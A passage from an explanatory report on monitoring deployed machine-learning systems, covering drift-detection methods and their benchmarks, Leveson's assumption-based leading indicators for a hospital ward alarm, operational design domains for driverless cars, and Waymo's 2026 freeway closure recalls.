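Suppose a model has been wrong on 10 per cent of its first 1,000 cases. Then *s* is 0.0095, and the alarm threshold is 0.1 + 3 × 0.0095, or about 12.85 per cent. If the error rate jumps to 30 per cent, *p* + *s* will typically cross the threshold a little over 100 cases later. If it rises only to 12 per cent, DDM will typically never raise an alarm. If the model had instead been wrong on 10 per cent of its first 10,000 cases, the threshold would be lower, at 10.9 per cent, and DDM would detect the rise to 12 per cent after about 4,800 more cases. But it would take about 300 cases to detect the jump to 30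 per cent, because it would average the new errors with a much longer record.

Other detectors discard old cases to avoid this delay. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, which keeps a window of recent errors and compares the averages of its older and newer parts. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN drops the older part. The window grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change, so nobody has to guess in advance how fast the world will change. Bifet and Gavaldà also proved limits on how often ADWIN gives false alarms and misses changes.

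The Page-Hinkley test adds up how far each error exceeds the average so far, minus a small tolerance, and signals an alarm when the total climbs more than a set threshold above its lowest point. With a tolerance of 0.005 and a threshold of 50, a jump in the error rate from 10 to 30 per cent adds slightly less than 0.2 per case, so the alarm comes after a little more than 250 cases. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

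Gama and colleagues tested DDM on census data from a single date, where the relation should have been stable, and it never raised an alarm. They took this as evidence that it resists false alarms. But in *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) found that DDM with default settings raised an alarm in 80 per cent of runs on artificial data without drift.

The model being monitored may explain some of this disagreement. Iovine and colleagues ran DDM on one artificial stream with three models. False alarms were about 238,000 cases apart on average with naive Bayes, a simple probability model, but only about 1,400 apart with a decision tree that grew as data arrived. Early luck can also cause a false alarm. A model that is wrong 10 per cent of the time has about a 4 per cent chance of getting its first 30 cases right. DDM would then record a minimum error rate of zero, and the next mistake would set off an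 alarm.

### Comparing inputs

Inputs are available immediately, so many teams test whether recent inputs differ from the training data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one input at a time. It compares the shares of old and new cases that fall below each possible value, then takes the largest gap. With *n* cases in each sample, a gap of more than about √(3.69/*n*) is significant at the 5 per cent level.

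The threshold is 0.061 with 1,000 cases in each sample and 0.0019 with a million. If the input is body temperature, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, samples of a million can detect a difference of about 0.002 °C in the average. The difference is real, but it will hardly affect the model. One remedy is to require a minimum size of change as well as statistical significance, as Oda's detector does.

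Testing many inputs produces alarms by chance. A team that tests 100 inputs a day at the 5 per cent level should expect five false alarms a day when nothing has changed. The team can instead train a classifier on all the inputs together to tell old cases from new ones, and raise an alarm if it succeeds. Oda warns that this fails if the inputs include something that always increases, such as a record number, because the classifier can then separate any two periods.

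Even a large, genuine change in the inputs may not reduce a model's accuracy. Leest and colleagues report that engineers use input drift as a stand-in for lost accuracy, although the two are only weakly correlated. A fault that erases a whole group of columns might have little effect on a model, while a short delay in updating one important column could do substantial damage.

### What unlabelled data cannot show

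In pure concept drift, P(Y|X) changes but P(X) does not. A detector that uses only inputs is therefore as likely to raise an alarm when there is drift as when there is none, and neither more data nor a better test can change that. The same is true of detectors that use the outputs of a frozen model, because those outputs depend only on the inputs.

Experiments support this argument. Oda tested an input classifier on two kinds of artificial stream in which only the outcome rule changed, and the classifier missed every change. It did detect a change in the inputs, within about 1,000 cases.

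Real changes often affect both the inputs and their relation to the outcome. Oda also used a benchmark of insect sensor recordings whose designers changed the conditions at five known points, and each change affected both. An input detector could have raised an alarm at the right moment, but it could not have shown that the relation had changed.

Some methods estimate a model's current accuracy without new labels, by reweighting old labelled records or adding up the model's own probabilities. For the ward alarm, if the patients' scores stayed the same, adding up the probabilities would give 80 expected true alarms both before and after the new disease arrived, even though the actual number fell to 40.

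Leest and colleagues use logs to identify data faults that could distort such estimates, reproduce those faults in old labelled data, and account separately for changes in the population. The method generally improved the estimates in their experiments, but it also uses no new labels, so it could not detect pure concept drift.

With labels, a detector can distinguish the two kinds of change. Oda's detector compares two classifiers trained to tell old cases from new ones, one using only the inputs and the other using the outcomes as well. If the second does better, the outcomes have changed in a way the inputs do not explain, which indicates concept drift. If the old and new inputs barely overlap, the first classifier separates them almost perfectly, and the second has little room to improve. The detector then reports that the periods cannot be compared, because even labelled data cannot show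 whether the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed for inputs that occur in only one period.

### Waiting for labels

Labels often arrive late. Leest and colleagues cite card fraud, which a bank may confirm only after an investigation or a customer's complaint, and loan defaults, which happen months after the lending decision. Sadeghian and colleagues describe the consequence as two clocks. If labels arrive τ cases late, at time *t* any calculation that needs them, such as the model's accuracy, can cover cases only up to *t* − τ, which they call the label frontier. Calculations that use only inputs or elapsed time can run up to *t*, the live edge.

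Suppose a fraud model handles 1,000 payments a day and labels take 30 days to arrive. On 1 June its error rate jumps from 10 to 30 per cent. The first labels that could show the change arrive on 1 July, after the model has made about 6,000 extra errors. A detector that needs 100 labelled cases then raises the alarm within a few hours, during which the model makes only about 20 further extra errors. Faster labels would therefore help far more than a better detector.

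Oda measured how late labels affect drift detection. With immediate labels, the detector found concept drift after 1,300 cases. With labels 1,000 cases late, it took 2,300 cases, and with labels 2,000 cases late, it took 3,300. The delay did not affect its detection of input changes, which needs no labels.

Repair also has to wait for labels. Sadeghian and colleagues allow retraining only when 70 per cent of a window of 2,700 cases is labelled. If labels arrive 800 cases late, retraining can't begin until about 2,690 cases after the estimated start of the drift, even if the alarm comes earlier.

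Live inputs are more useful for finding broken data. Sadeghian and colleagues check each input for missing values, an average or spread far from normal, and values that have stopped changing. They had to refine these checks after problems on real data. A sensor that is normally idle for long periods looked broken, so they set a separate limit for each input. A fault that replaced readings with random values from the normal range could leave the average and spread almost unchanged, so they also measured how much an input usually changes from one case to the next. None of these checks can detect pure concept drift.

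An error-based detector can limit harm but cannot prevent all of it, because it counts errors that have already happened. People sometimes get feedback before the official labels arrive, as Michigan's nurses and Zillow's managers did.

### Checking every day

Most statistical tests assume a single look at the data. If a hospital tests one input on a fresh sample every day at the 5 per cent level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 per cent.

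Sequential tests avoid this problem, and one type, the *e-process*, works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose a model's normal error rate is 10 per cent. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 2.8 whenever the model is wrong and by 0.8 whenever the model is right. At the normal error rate the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bets are fair and the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The hospital can therefore check after every case indefinitely and raise an alarm at 20, with at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm overall.

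If the error rate is 30 per cent from the start, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 20 cases. However, the stake shrinks while the model works well. After 1,000 cases at the normal rate, it is so small that a rise to 30 per cent takes about 660 cases to detect. Oda solves this by running several processes with different starting times and dividing the permitted false-alarm rate among them.

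This guarantee also assumes that the normal error rate is at most 10 per cent for every case, given the cases before it. If the model is usually worse at weekends, the weekend bets favour an alarm even when nothing has drifted. Oda's version bets on the two classifiers instead, and its guarantee strictly concerns what those classifiers measure, which may differ from the true change if they are poor. It also covers only the period up to the next alarm, so a team that restarts the monitor after each alarm must also divide the false-alarm rate across the restarts.

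Oda found that the e-process gave no false alarms and took 20 per cent longer than repeated ordinary testing. The extra caution mattered most for borderline changes, where repeated testing reached a decision in 63 per cent of runs but split almost evenly between the two possible answers.

WATCH, a 2025 method, combines sequential betting with reweighting. It scores how unusual each new case is and adjusts the scores so that mild changes in the inputs do not cause alarms. The adjustment requires an accurate estimate of how the inputs have changed. In Oda's reimplementation, WATCH found one kind of abrupt concept drift within 34 to 51 cases, much faster than Oda's own detector. But at a strict setting it missed three of five subtler changes and still raised false alarms on two of five unchanged streams. These results may not hold for the original software.

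### How detectors compare

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent comparison on real data in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, testing 14 detectors on seven datasets, including electricity prices, weather and gas-sensor readings. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, introduced one change at a random point, and repeated this 50 times for each type of change. For each dataset, they tuned the detectors on the other six. They counted an alarm as correct if it came within a set number of cases after the change, between 500 and 2,500 depending on the dataset.

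The table gives the average F1 scores of some of the detectors for sudden changes. A score of 1 means that a detector found every change and gave no false alarms.

| Detector | What it measures | Input columns scrambled | One outcome relabelled | One outcome made rarer | High values of one input removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | Errors | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| STEPD | Errors | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
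| ADWIN | Errors | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| DDM | Errors | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Page-Hinkley | Errors | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| ABCD(X) | Inputs | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| STUDD | Outputs | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The input detector ABCD(X) was almost perfect when the input columns changed places and scored zero when only the outcomes changed, as the argument about unlabelled data predicts. It also did badly when high values of a single input disappeared, so an input detector can miss some changes in the inputs. STUDD measures how well a second model imitates the main one. It detected some of the relabelled outcomes, perhaps because the main model kept learning from new labels in these experiments, which would have changed its outputs.

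Detectors generally scored lower on gradual changes. When one outcome gradually took on a different label, SEED, one of the best detectors overall, caught 59 per cent of the changes, but only 23 per cent of its alarms were correct. Another detector, GMA, caught nearly every change of every type, but 5 to 8 per cent of its alarms were correct. The test conditions were also easier than most real ones, because labels arrived immediately and shuffling the data had removed any seasonal patterns.

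Iovine and colleagues compared ten detectors on 16 artificial and real streams, using default settings, and found that none was best on every measure. ADWIN found the most changes but was prone to false alarms. DDM and Page-Hinkley gave few false alarms but reacted slowly.

Oda reports no false alarms and no missed changes for the two-classifier detector in 40 runs on artificial streams. It took 500 to 1,650 cases to detect a change, compared with 90 to 690 for Page-Hinkley. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9 per cent, and Oda designed both the detector and the test. Oda also tried to adjust the older detectors to give no false alarms on unchanged data. No DDM setting achieved this, and Page-Hinkley, once adjusted, missed every change in one type of stream.

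Some comparisons score a detector by how accurate the model is after the detector triggers retraining. Khan and Sadaoui did this for 15 detectors on eight streams. Among the detectors that track error rates, FTDD scored highest on sudden artificial changes and lowest on the two real streams. Cerqueira and colleagues object that such scores mix the quality of the detector with the model's ability to adapt.

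It is hard to separate a detector's performance from its model's in any of these tests. On the electricity data, Page-Hinkley scored 0.00 with two models and 0.78, close to the best score, with another, although Cerqueira and colleagues say the ranking of detectors was largely the same across all five models. A published ranking is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will perform with a particular hospital's or bank's model. The organisation could learn more by adding artificial changes to its own past records, running its own model on them, and delaying the labels by as long as they take to arrive in practice.

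## Which assumptions should be watched besides the data?

The safety of a hospital ward alarm depends on whether nurses still answer it and whether the ward has begun to admit children, but the data that reach a drift detector may not show either. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, sets out a programme for watching such conditions. She argues that all engineering rests on assumptions about how a system and its surroundings will behave, and that engineers should write down the ones that safety depends on and keep checking them. She defines a *leading indicator* as a warning sign that one of these assumptions has failed or is weakening.

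Leveson took the idea from RAND, an American research institute. According to the *STPA Handbook*, RAND developed *assumption-based planning* in the late 1980s to help the US Army with its medium- and long-term plans. Leveson applied the method to engineering and borrowed some of its vocabulary.

### Why more measurements are not enough

Many companies already track general warning signs, such as maintenance backlogs and small leaks, but Leveson thinks decades of work on such measures have achieved little. In her 2026 paper on loss prevention, she adds that leaks would not have revealed the growing risk before the major chemical and oil accidents of recent decades. She also argues, in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Leading Indicators in the Petrochemical Industry* (2013), that asking people to notice "weak signals" is asking the impossible, because there are always many signals that do not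 precede an accident.

Leveson's example of measurement without a purpose is NASA's space shuttle programme, which was collecting 600 metrics a month just before *Columbia* broke up on re-entry in 2003. She says none of them helped to predict the accident or to show that the programme was becoming riskier, though she is judging in hindsight and cites her own study. A hospital could easily build something similar. A data-drift dashboard, which compares recent data with training data, would show 600 numbers for a model with 100 inputs and six statistics on each.

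People who start from a system's assumptions may find things to measure that they would miss by looking only at its data. Leveson helped certify TCAS, a device that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers assumed that there would be at most 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, and that every aircraft would carry a working transponder, a radio that reports its identity and altitude. TCAS can't display an aircraft without one, so its data would look normal even if such aircraft became common. Somebody has to check the transponder assumption another way.

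### Four ways to look after an assumption

Leveson distinguishes four things that an organisation can do about an assumption:

- *Shaping actions* keep it true. Engineers might fit an interlock that forces two steps to happen in the right order.
- *Hedging actions* prepare for its failure. A chemical plant might have a system that shuts it down if other controls do not work.
- *Signposts* are future events, chosen during design, that trigger a planned response. For TCAS, one might be a decision to let aircraft fly closer together.
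- *Assumption checking* happens during operation, through audits, surveys or recorded data. It can find changes that nobody planned or announced.

The categories overlap a little. Leveson's 2015 paper gives performance audits as an example of hedging, while the handbook puts them under assumption checking. Signposts and assumption checking are easier to tell apart, because a signpost works only if somebody knows about the change.

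*A Systems Engineering Approach to Safety Performance Indicators and Accident Causality* (Thomas and Malmquist, 2018) shows how to derive a safety indicator from a hazard. Each pilot of an airliner has a flight director, a display that guides steering. If only one pilot switches theirs off, the pilot flying may misunderstand what the automatic throttle is doing and may pull the nose up at too low a speed. The crew's procedures assume that both displays go off together. The indicator checks this assumption by comparing the two switches in recorded flight data.

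For every indicator, Leveson wants a record of the assumption, how and when somebody will check it, and what they will do if it is false. Planning the response in advance makes it harder to explain away bad news. She also wants named people responsible, sometimes from outside the project. The designers of TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, assumed that airlines trained pilots to obey it over conflicting instructions from air traffic controllers. One of the airlines in the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, had not trained its pilots this way for a long time, and apparently nobody was checking.

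The 1984 gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, shows the danger of adjusting a warning instead of the process. Before the leak, plant staff turned off the refrigeration that kept the methyl isocyanate cool, then raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match. An audit two years earlier had reported many of the plant's faults, but the owner never made sure they were fixed. A hospital that loosens a drift alarm because it goes off too often takes a similar risk unless it first finds out why.

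### Whether it could fail, or how likely it is to fail

Engineers usually rank risks by severity and probability. Leveson replaces probability with *vulnerability*, which depends only on whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. Vulnerable assumptions stay under consideration, and the severity of the resulting hazard determines their priority.

Her main reason is that probabilities for new systems are often guesses. Boeing estimated that the 787 would have one lithium-ion battery problem in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000, almost 400 times the estimated rate. People also tend to give slow, cumulative changes a lower probability than dramatic ones, which matters particularly for drift. Once engineers dismiss a hazard as improbable, they may never reconsider it. The handbook's example is evidently the Moerdijk catalyst, which engineers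 had judged inert in the 1970s.

Leveson concedes that plausibility is arguably a stand-in for probability, and she allows exceptions for events such as a meteorite hitting an aircraft, which is possible but which engineers can treat as impossible. In practice, a hospital also cannot work out how often to check an assumption from a yes-or-no answer about whether it could fail, and almost any assumption about a hospital could fail within ten years. Leveson accepts that probability estimates are fairly uncontroversial when there is good historical data and future use resembles the past, and hospitals have some such data. The calibration of the ward system that Kopanitsa followed had worsened within six months, so an annual check would be too rare for a system like it. It seems sensible to use vulnerability to decide which assumptions to list and experience to decide how often to check them.

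### A list for a hospital alarm

Consider again the ward alarm that predicts from pulse and temperature which patients will deteriorate. Suppose its developers trained it on adults and counted a transfer to intensive care as deterioration. A hospital that applied Leveson's programme might produce a list like this:

| Assumption | Indicator | Owner | Planned response | Visible on an input-drift dashboard? |
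|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient mix resembles the training records | Monthly admissions by specialty; a ward opens or closes | Ward manager | Test the alarm on the new group before using it there | Often |
| Staff record deterioration in the same way | Quarterly review of 50 patient notes; a coding rule changes | Head of clinical coding | Match old and new codes before any retraining | No |
| Nurses answer alarms promptly | Weekly median time from alarm to bedside check | Head nurse | Ask nurses why, then adjust staffing or the threshold | No |
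| Thermometers and pulse monitors read as before | Regular test against a reference device; the hospital buys new devices | Equipment engineer | Recalibrate, or correct the readings | Often, but not the cause |
| Doctors treat the same signs in the same way | A committee changes a treatment protocol | Committee chair | Compare predictions with outcomes from the first day of the change | No |
| All patients are adults | Date of birth of every patient with a score | Clinical AI committee | Withhold the score and use a children's chart | Not while there are few children |

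The dashboard can detect a change of thermometers. If new ones read 0.3 °C too low, and temperatures have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the largest gap in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would be about 0.24, above the 0.061 needed for an alarm with 1,000 readings in each sample. But the dashboard can't distinguish this from patients who really are cooler, while the equipment engineer knows whether the hospital bought new thermometers.

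If nurses responded to alarms more slowly, the dashboard would not change. If they promptly answer 72 of every 80 true alarms in the first month but only 36 a year later, half the benefit is lost, even though the model is as accurate as before. Such changes are fairly common in hospitals. Leveson writes in *Safety-III* that doctors and nurses in busy outpatient units often waive safety controls, such as checklists, to save time.

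A change in treatment alters what the readings mean. If doctors begin to give antibiotics to every patient with a fever, and this prevents half of the deteriorations that the alarm used to predict, the alarm will still sound for 170 patients in 1,000, but only 40 of those alarms will be true instead of 80. A detector that counts errors could find this once the outcomes arrive, but the committee knows the date of the change in advance. That date can be useful to the model. The French electricity forecasts improved most when researchers gave the model the date lockdown began.

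A change in how outcomes are recorded can make a good model look bad. Suppose the hospital opens an intermediate unit, and 30 of the 100 patients who deteriorate now go there instead of to intensive care. If the alarm sounded for 24 of them, records that count only intensive care transfers will show 56 true alarms instead of 80, and the share of alarms that are true will seem to fall from 47 to 33 per cent. Neither the patients nor the alarm's ability to identify them has changed. A detector that counts errors would still report drift, and retraining on the new records would train the model to miss some patients who need help.

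### Children and pacemakers

Age is the clearest case for checking an assumption directly. A healthy toddler's pulse would be worrying in an adult, so the alarm could be wrong about most small children. If 20 of 1,000 patients are children, they can widen the gap between old and new readings by at most 0.02, well below the 0.061 required for the test to detect a change. Checking dates of birth would find the first child.

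The hazard analysis for pacemakers also assumed adult patients. Traditional pacemakers are too large for infants. Children are only about 1 per cent of recipients, according to HospiMedica's *Miniaturized Pacemaker for Newborns Found Safe and Effective* (2025), so an average over all recipients would be a poor measure of how well the devices work in children.

The doctors knew the patients were children. According to Medical Brief, a news site, manufacturers have little financial incentive to develop devices for so few patients, and there are rarely enough children for the large trials that US regulators require. Heart specialists therefore constantly use devices that companies have tested only on adults. So a planned response has to do more than forbid the new use. If the software withholds scores for patients under 18 (a shaping action), the ward also needs another way to watch them, such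 as a paper chart designed for children (a hedging action).

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

TCAS's designers could list many of their assumptions because they had made the design decisions. A network's parameters come from training, and nobody can tell from them everything its accuracy depends on. The image models in Holzinger and Colletti's study may have relied on hairstyles, which no developer would have thought to list. Leveson's programme reduces this problem but does not solve it. It helps because all six assumptions about the ward alarm concern the hospital and its records, so people who know the hospital could list them without examining the network.

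Signposts can also help people find assumptions that are not on the list. Leveson describes a hospital that introduced a new type of surgery for which patients needed a particular drug beforehand. The nurse had never given it before similar operations, and nobody told her that this one was different. Everyone involved thought somebody else was giving it. The problem occurred three times before an investigation traced the causes. Probably nobody would have listed "nurses do not need to give this drug" as an assumption, but a rule that every new type of surgery triggers a review of who does what might have uncovered it.

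Researchers in *resilience engineering*, a rival school of safety research, object more broadly that every design is incomplete and that operators must adapt their work to fill the gaps, according to Surfing Complexity's blog post *Safe by design* (2020). Leveson answers that operators can do this only if the system gives them accurate, timely information and a way to intervene. Michigan's nurses could see their patients and did not need a list of assumptions, but they did need the committee that received their complaints and could turn the sepsis alert off.

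Another worry is that the list of assumptions may never end. The handbook says it may be very long, and Leveson makes it longer by refusing to discard unlikely failures. Controls add assumptions too. TCAS lets pilots silence its instructions, so its designers had to assume that pilots would do this only during takeoff or on the final approach to parallel runways.

Leveson replies that good design can enforce many assumptions and that signposts limit when people must check the rest. She wrote the TCAS specification, including its assumptions, alone in her spare time over a few months. After the *Columbia* accident, she and her colleagues analysed a new body that NASA set up to make technical safety decisions independently of the shuttle's managers. They listed 250 risks, most of which did not need continual assessment. That was fewer than half the number of metrics NASA had been collecting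 each month. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, which Leveson wrote with Nicolas Dulac and Karen Marais, adds that analysts can prevent whole classes of accidents without predicting each one. For example, withholding scores from children prevents every accident that begins with a child's wrong score.

These replies are more convincing for aircraft than for hospitals, which may run dozens of models and change their procedures every month. A hospital could save effort by organising its list around events instead of models, so that one notice about new thermometers goes to the owner of every model that uses temperature.

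### Evidence that the programme works

There is little controlled evidence that the programme prevents accidents. Leveson says her experience with TCAS is "clearly not scientific proof". Thomas and Malmquist describe the method as quick and more comprehensive than other approaches, but give no data.

Leveson reports one field trial, in which Ioannis Dokas and colleagues applied a related method called EWaSAP to a drinking-water treatment plant. It produced 43 warning signs, of which the plant was already using 6. Managers and staff thought 14 of the 43 important enough to add to the plant's safety management system. The trial had no comparison plant and did not measure whether accidents or near misses became rarer. A drop in major accidents would be hard to detect because they are rare, a problem that Leveson also raises about testing probabilistic methods.

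The evidence is slightly better for the hazard analysis that supplies the assumptions. Leveson describes a 2022 comparison at a fertiliser plant, where one team used HAZOP on part of the plant before it went into operation. After a later fire, a second team that knew nothing about it used STPA on the same part. The HAZOP team had recommended 436 actions but missed a valve requirement that contributed to the fire. The STPA team anticipated the causes with less than half the people and time. The comparison covered one plant and one incident, and it did not test whether anyone would have kept checking the assumptions afterwards.

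NASA's experience suggests that this later step is difficult. Leveson's analysis had identified ways the new safety body might lose its influence. For example, slow approvals might lead engineers to work around it, so she suggested review times as an indicator. According to the *STPA Handbook*, the US Government Accountability Office later documented that the body's independence had eroded. Leveson writes that its assumptions "should have been part of a leading indicators program", which implies that NASA did not monitor them this way.

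## How can the conditions a system was built for be stated and enforced?

A ward manager can check once a month whether a hospital alarm still suits its patients, but a driverless car can take only seconds to leave the conditions its engineers planned for. The car therefore has to do some of the checking itself, and the engineers have to state those conditions precisely, in what they call the operational design domain (ODD).

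An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". This is the usual definition, which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) quotes from J3016, a document published by SAE International, an engineering body that sets vehicle standards. The conditions can concern places, weather or time of day, and they can require certain kinds of road or traffic to be present or absent.

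J3016 also sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver supervises it throughout. At Level 3 the car does all the driving inside its ODD, and a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no such person, because it can bring itself to a safe stop, and a Level 5 car has no ODD limits. Below Level 5, each feature can have its own ODD. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) gives two examples, a Level 3 feature for heavy traffic on freeways and a Level 4 feature for a city centre with an electronic boundary.

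### Writing an ODD

An international standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), sorts the conditions in an ODD under three headings:

- *Scenery* is everything that stays in one place, such as roads, junctions and temporary structures. Traffic lights and movable bridges count as scenery.
- *Environmental conditions* are weather, light, particles in the air such as dust, and the car's data connections.
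- *Dynamic elements* are the other road users and the car itself.

An entry can include a condition, exclude it, or allow it only in combination with another. The boundaries should be objective, so "heavy rain" would be a poor entry and "more than 10 mm of rain an hour" a good one. A short ODD for an imaginary driverless taxi might look like this:

| Heading | Allowed | Not allowed | How the taxi could tell |
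|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery: roads | Mapped streets and freeways in one city, with limits up to 65 mph | Unpaved roads | Satellite position and map |
| Scenery: temporary structures | Road works on streets with limits up to 35 mph | Closed freeway lanes | Cameras, laser sensors, the highway agency's list of closures |
| Environment: weather | Rain up to 10 mm an hour, but above 5 mm only at 45 mph or less | Snow; standing water deeper than 10 cm | Rain sensor, thermometer, forecast; nothing measures the water's depth |
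| Environment: light and connections | Day and night, with a link to remote staff | Loss of the link for over 30 seconds | Status of the link |
| Dynamic elements: traffic | Cars, cyclists, pedestrians | Crowds in the road | Cameras, police notices |
| Dynamic elements: the taxi | Speeds up to 65 mph | Higher speeds | Wheel sensors |

The last column is not part of ISO's scheme, which sets no requirements for monitoring the conditions. An ODD can therefore follow the standard and still contain limits that the car cannot check.

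ISO also distinguishes the ODD from the *target operational domain*, the real conditions where the car will work. If it snows in the taxi's city ten days a year, snow is in the target domain but outside the ODD, and the company needs a plan for those days. ISO accepts that no ODD will list everything a car may meet, so the car also needs a fallback manoeuvre.

### Declared, covered and recognised

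The conditions a company declares in a system's operational design domain (ODD) rarely match those its training and testing covered, or those the system can recognise while running, and each mismatch creates a different hazard.

A system may operate in conditions that the ODD allows but the tests barely covered, usually combinations of conditions. Suppose that 30 per cent of a company's test miles are at night, 5 per cent are in rain and 1 per cent pass road works. If these are independent, a million miles of testing include only about 150 miles past road works on a rainy night. The car will still drive in that combination without any warning, because it is inside the ODD. A narrower ODD is easier to cover with tests. One of ASAM's examples, a system for dry, four-lane divided motorways, probably leaves far fewer combinations to test than its other example, a shuttle on city routes with pedestrians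 and cyclists.

Another mismatch occurs when the system works well in conditions that the ODD excludes. People who use it in those conditions without trouble may come to trust it, even in the rare case that it cannot handle.

The car may also be unable to detect a boundary of its ODD, so it crosses the boundary and keeps driving as if nothing had changed. A false exit, in which the car wrongly detects that it has left its ODD, is also dangerous if the car responds by stopping in fast traffic.

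A robot can become less safe without crossing any declared boundary. Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, applied STPA to a warehouse robot that works among people. Its ODD specifies brightness between 1,000 and 10,000 lux. In one scenario, the warehouse lights shift from a warm white to a cooler one over three months, and the robot's perception accuracy falls from 98.2 to 91.7 per cent. The error rate more than quadruples while the brightness stays within limits, so a monitor that checked only the ODD would never raise an alarm. Negri labels this concept drift, although a change in how the same scene looks is closer to covariate shift. The figures are illustrative and were not measured in a real warehouse. In the same analysis, the ODD allows 40 robots in a zone, but another scenario describes the system as designed for 20.

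### From noticing an exit to stopping safely

Enforcing an ODD takes four steps:

1. The car senses the condition, for example by measuring rainfall or looking up its position on a map.
2. It compares the reading with the ODD.
3. It concludes that it has left the ODD or is about to.
4. It hands over to a person or brings itself to a stop in a place that is as safe as possible, which engineers call a *minimal risk condition*.

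Under University of York guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems, developers should show that all of this works, as well as the driving itself. If they cannot show that the car is safe enough within its stated conditions, the guidance suggests restricting those conditions further.

The third step often has to happen early. A car at 65 mph covers 29 metres a second and needs about 140 metres to stop if it brakes fairly gently, at 3 metres per second squared. If it recognises a closed lane from 150 metres away, it has a third of a second to start braking. If it must instead hand over to a person who needs ten seconds to take in the scene, it travels another 290 metres before the person can begin to brake, so it has to recognise the closure from about 430 metres away. At Level 3 the person may also fail to respond, and ISO and SAE International give stopping in the lane as a possible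 last resort. That may be the best choice left, but a stationary car on a freeway is a hazard.

Cars and robots can also slow down without stopping. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead and slows down until it gets a better view. Negri proposes that the warehouse robot slow to 0.5 metres a second within two seconds of detecting drift, unfamiliar inputs or a failing sensor. At its top speed of 2 metres a second, the robot could travel up to four metres in that time, so the slower speed would not protect somebody close by, who would still depend on the robot recognising a person and stopping.

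All four steps rely on the first one. If the car cannot sense a condition, it cannot check that condition against the ODD or enforce the limit. The National Academies point out that a detector built with machine learning makes mistakes, so the car will sometimes be wrong about whether it is inside its ODD. These mistakes may also happen at the moments when the car is in danger. If its camera system misreads cones in the dark, the car could steer into a closed lane and also register that lane as open. A separate source, such as a highway agency's schedule of closures, would not fail in the same way.

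When a system cannot sense a condition directly, engineers can enforce a stricter limit on something it can sense. A taxi that cannot detect black ice could stay off the road whenever the temperature is below 3 °C and the road is wet. It would miss many trips it could have made safely, and it would still be at risk if ice had formed earlier and the air had since warmed above 3 °C.

### Waymo's freeway closures

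Several times in 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had to stop its cars from driving in some of the conditions it had declared for them. Its recall reports, published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), show that enforcement failed at different steps.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), Waymo describes an empty car that came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. The car slowed down after detecting water that it might not be able to cross, but then wrongly drove on. On the same day, Waymo narrowed the cars' approved scope of operation, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This stricter limit depends on conditions the company can check, but it would not help if a water main burst on a dry day.

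Closed freeway lanes were harder to recognise. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), also written by Waymo, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times in April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones around a closed lane. Waymo said the May entries may have happened because the software did not recognise the construction zone or because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of events. It then updated the software to recognise construction zones better and to slow down when the car might be in one. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

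The entries continued, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. A spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026) that recurring entries into zones with workers and equipment posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". He also cited a car that appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic. The restriction will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

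The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). It also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the company knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events and was still working on a remedy.

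These counts total 24 entries since April, but they do not give a failure rate. Eight entries in 37 days would mean a 99 per cent success rate if the cars had met 800 closures, and 90 per cent if they had met 80. The fleet was also larger in the autumn than in the spring. Waymo says its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That could also be true, since closed lanes make up a tiny share of the miles, but the overall figure would not reassure a road crew, whose safety depends on cars staying out of closed lanes.

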